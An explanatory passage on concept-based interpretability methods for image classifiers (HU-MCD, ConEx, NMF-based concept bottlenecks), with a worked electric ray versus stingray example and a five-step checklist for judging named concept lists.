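Restricting concepts more tightly to things with names and outlines makes them easier to recognise, but the method can then miss more of the evidence the network uses. Two methods, HU-MCD and ConEx, apply this restriction in advance, and HU-MCD is the less restrictive. It has no word list, and for the class "tailed frog" it found human hands, which a list of frog attributes would probably not include. ConEx favours parts of the object in both its word list and its second filter. Even so, the ImageNet concepts that passed the filter covered on average only 37% of the object's area.

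ConEx's experiments show that stricter filtering can remove useful concepts. Raising both thresholds to 40% reduced the number of concepts for ImageNet from 4,602 to 1,022. (Elsewhere the paper gives the original number as 3,602.) The insertion score fell from about 59 to 57.4, and the deletion score worsened from about 8 to 10.6. Looser thresholds, which keep more concepts, also made both scores worse.

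In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) used a different method to measure what is lost by choosing concepts in advance. They extracted concepts from existing classifiers with NMF and trained a new linear classifier on them. Post-hoc CBM and Label-free CBM do the same with concepts chosen beforehand, which Post-hoc CBM takes from human annotations and Label-free CBM takes from a language model's list. ConEx creates its word list with Label-free CBM's procedure.

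| Accuracy | ImageNet | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| NMF concepts, named later if at all | 79.0% | 74.6% | 50.9% |
| Concepts from a language model | 78.1% | 74.4% | 50.7% |
| Concepts annotated by people | – | 58.8% | – |

On birds, the 112 annotated concepts lost 18 points, but 212 concepts from a language model lost barely more than 200 NMF concepts did. A list of words can therefore be enough to classify well. But it may not describe the original classifier, because a new classifier can reach the same answers from different evidence. On ImageNet, the word-based classifier also used an average of 4,238 concepts per image, too many for a person to read, while the NMF-based one, which included a step for selecting concepts, used 21.

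### Dots on a ray

One of the errors that Schrodi and colleagues examined turns on a texture. Their NMF-based classifier took an electric ray for a stingray, with scores of 1.65 and 1.97. They had named the concepts by hand after extraction. These were the largest contributions to each score:

| Concept | Contribution to "stingray" | Contribution to "electric ray" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue/green dots | 1.77 | 0.59 |
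| Blue dotted ray skin | 1.67 | 0.89 |
| Dotted ray skin | −0.93 | 0.62 |
| Green | −0.36 | not in the top five |
| ? | −0.20 | not in the top five |
| Sand ground | not in the top five | 0.23 |
| Meadow | not in the top five | −0.18 |

Without the contribution of "blue/green dots", "electric ray" would have won by 1.06 to 0.20. The dots therefore decided between two kinds of ray that have the same general shape. Nobody has published an analysis of this photograph with HU-MCD, ConEx or ConceptScope, but we can infer the likely result from how these methods work.

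HU-MCD would probably receive the whole ray as one segment. Single dots are probably smaller than the minimum segment size of 1% of the image, and "dottedness" is a property of the ray rather than a separate region for SAM to outline. Dotted and plain rays could then end up in one concept. Its subspace might include a direction for the dots, so the importance score could still reflect them. But people would see a row of rays and call the concept "ray", a label that doesn't explain why the classifier predicted one kind of ray rather than the other.

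ConEx can produce a vector for "spotted skin" only if GPT-4o lists something like it for one of the classes. GroundedSAM then has to outline the spotted skin, and it will probably outline the whole ray. Suppose that a layer has one channel each for ray bodies, spots and sand. A spotted ray produces (3, 2, 0) and sand produces (0, 0, 2), so with sand as the contrast, the vector for "spotted skin" is (3, 2, −2). Its dot product is 9 with a plain ray, (3, 0, 0), but only 4 with a spotted sponge, (0, 2, 0), so it mostly detects rays rather than spots.

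Using plain rays as the contrast would fix this, since (3, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 0) = (0, 2, 0). *ConEx* suggests an optional step that excludes contrasting concepts whose activations are similar to the target's, and reports that this improved its quality measures. The step probably makes concepts easier to separate, but it would also remove the plain rays needed to isolate the dots.

Extracting concepts before naming them makes the dots more likely to be found. If some images show dots without rays and others show rays without dots, NMF or an SAE can assign them separate vectors, even if no one has thought of the word "dots". ConceptScope's SAE might also have a feature for dots, but it would show that CLIP represents dots, not that this classifier uses them. Testing whether the classifier uses them would require training the SAE on the classifier's own activations.

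Naming the extracted concepts can still lose information. "Dotted ray skin" and "blue dotted ray skin" sound almost alike, but one counts against "stingray" and the other counts strongly for it. A filter for shortcuts might delete "sand ground", which added 0.23 to the score for "electric ray". Deleting unnamed concepts would remove the one marked "?", which matters about as much. To explain an existing classifier, it therefore makes more sense to extract concepts from its own activations, name those that can be named, and keep the others on the list with their contributions.

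### How to check a list of named concepts

Someone who receives a list such as "floppy ears, black nose, wavy fur" as an explanation of a classifier can work through five checks.

1. Source. Find out which network, layer and images the vectors came from, and whether the words came before or after them. If the vectors came from another network, such as CLIP, the list contains only hypotheses about this one. Ask how many candidates the researchers discarded and by what rule. If the words came first, ask which segments served as the contrast.

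2. Fidelity. Measure it on new images, using only the listed concepts. ConEx's vectors come without coefficients for this, but least squares can supply them. If the original method also found unnamed or filtered concepts, add them back and repeat the test. A large improvement means that the names leave out something the classifier needs.

3. Importance. For each concept, ask for the size and sign of its effect on this prediction, and compare it with the effect of random directions of similar strength. If the measurement involved hiding pixels, ask what replaced them. For the few concepts that matter most, edit the photograph itself, for instance by removing the dots but leaving the ray.

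4. Stability. Repeat the extraction with other images and another random seed. With a word-based method, also generate the word list again and change the contrasting segments. Compare the effects of matched concepts as well as their vectors, and check whether a new set of example images leads to the same names.

5. Human tests. Give people new images from the whole range of coefficients, including zero, and have them judge whether each named concept is active. Mix in names that belong to other concepts to see how often people accept a wrong one. Then have them predict the classifier's answers, including some of its mistakes, and compare them with people who saw the same images without the list.
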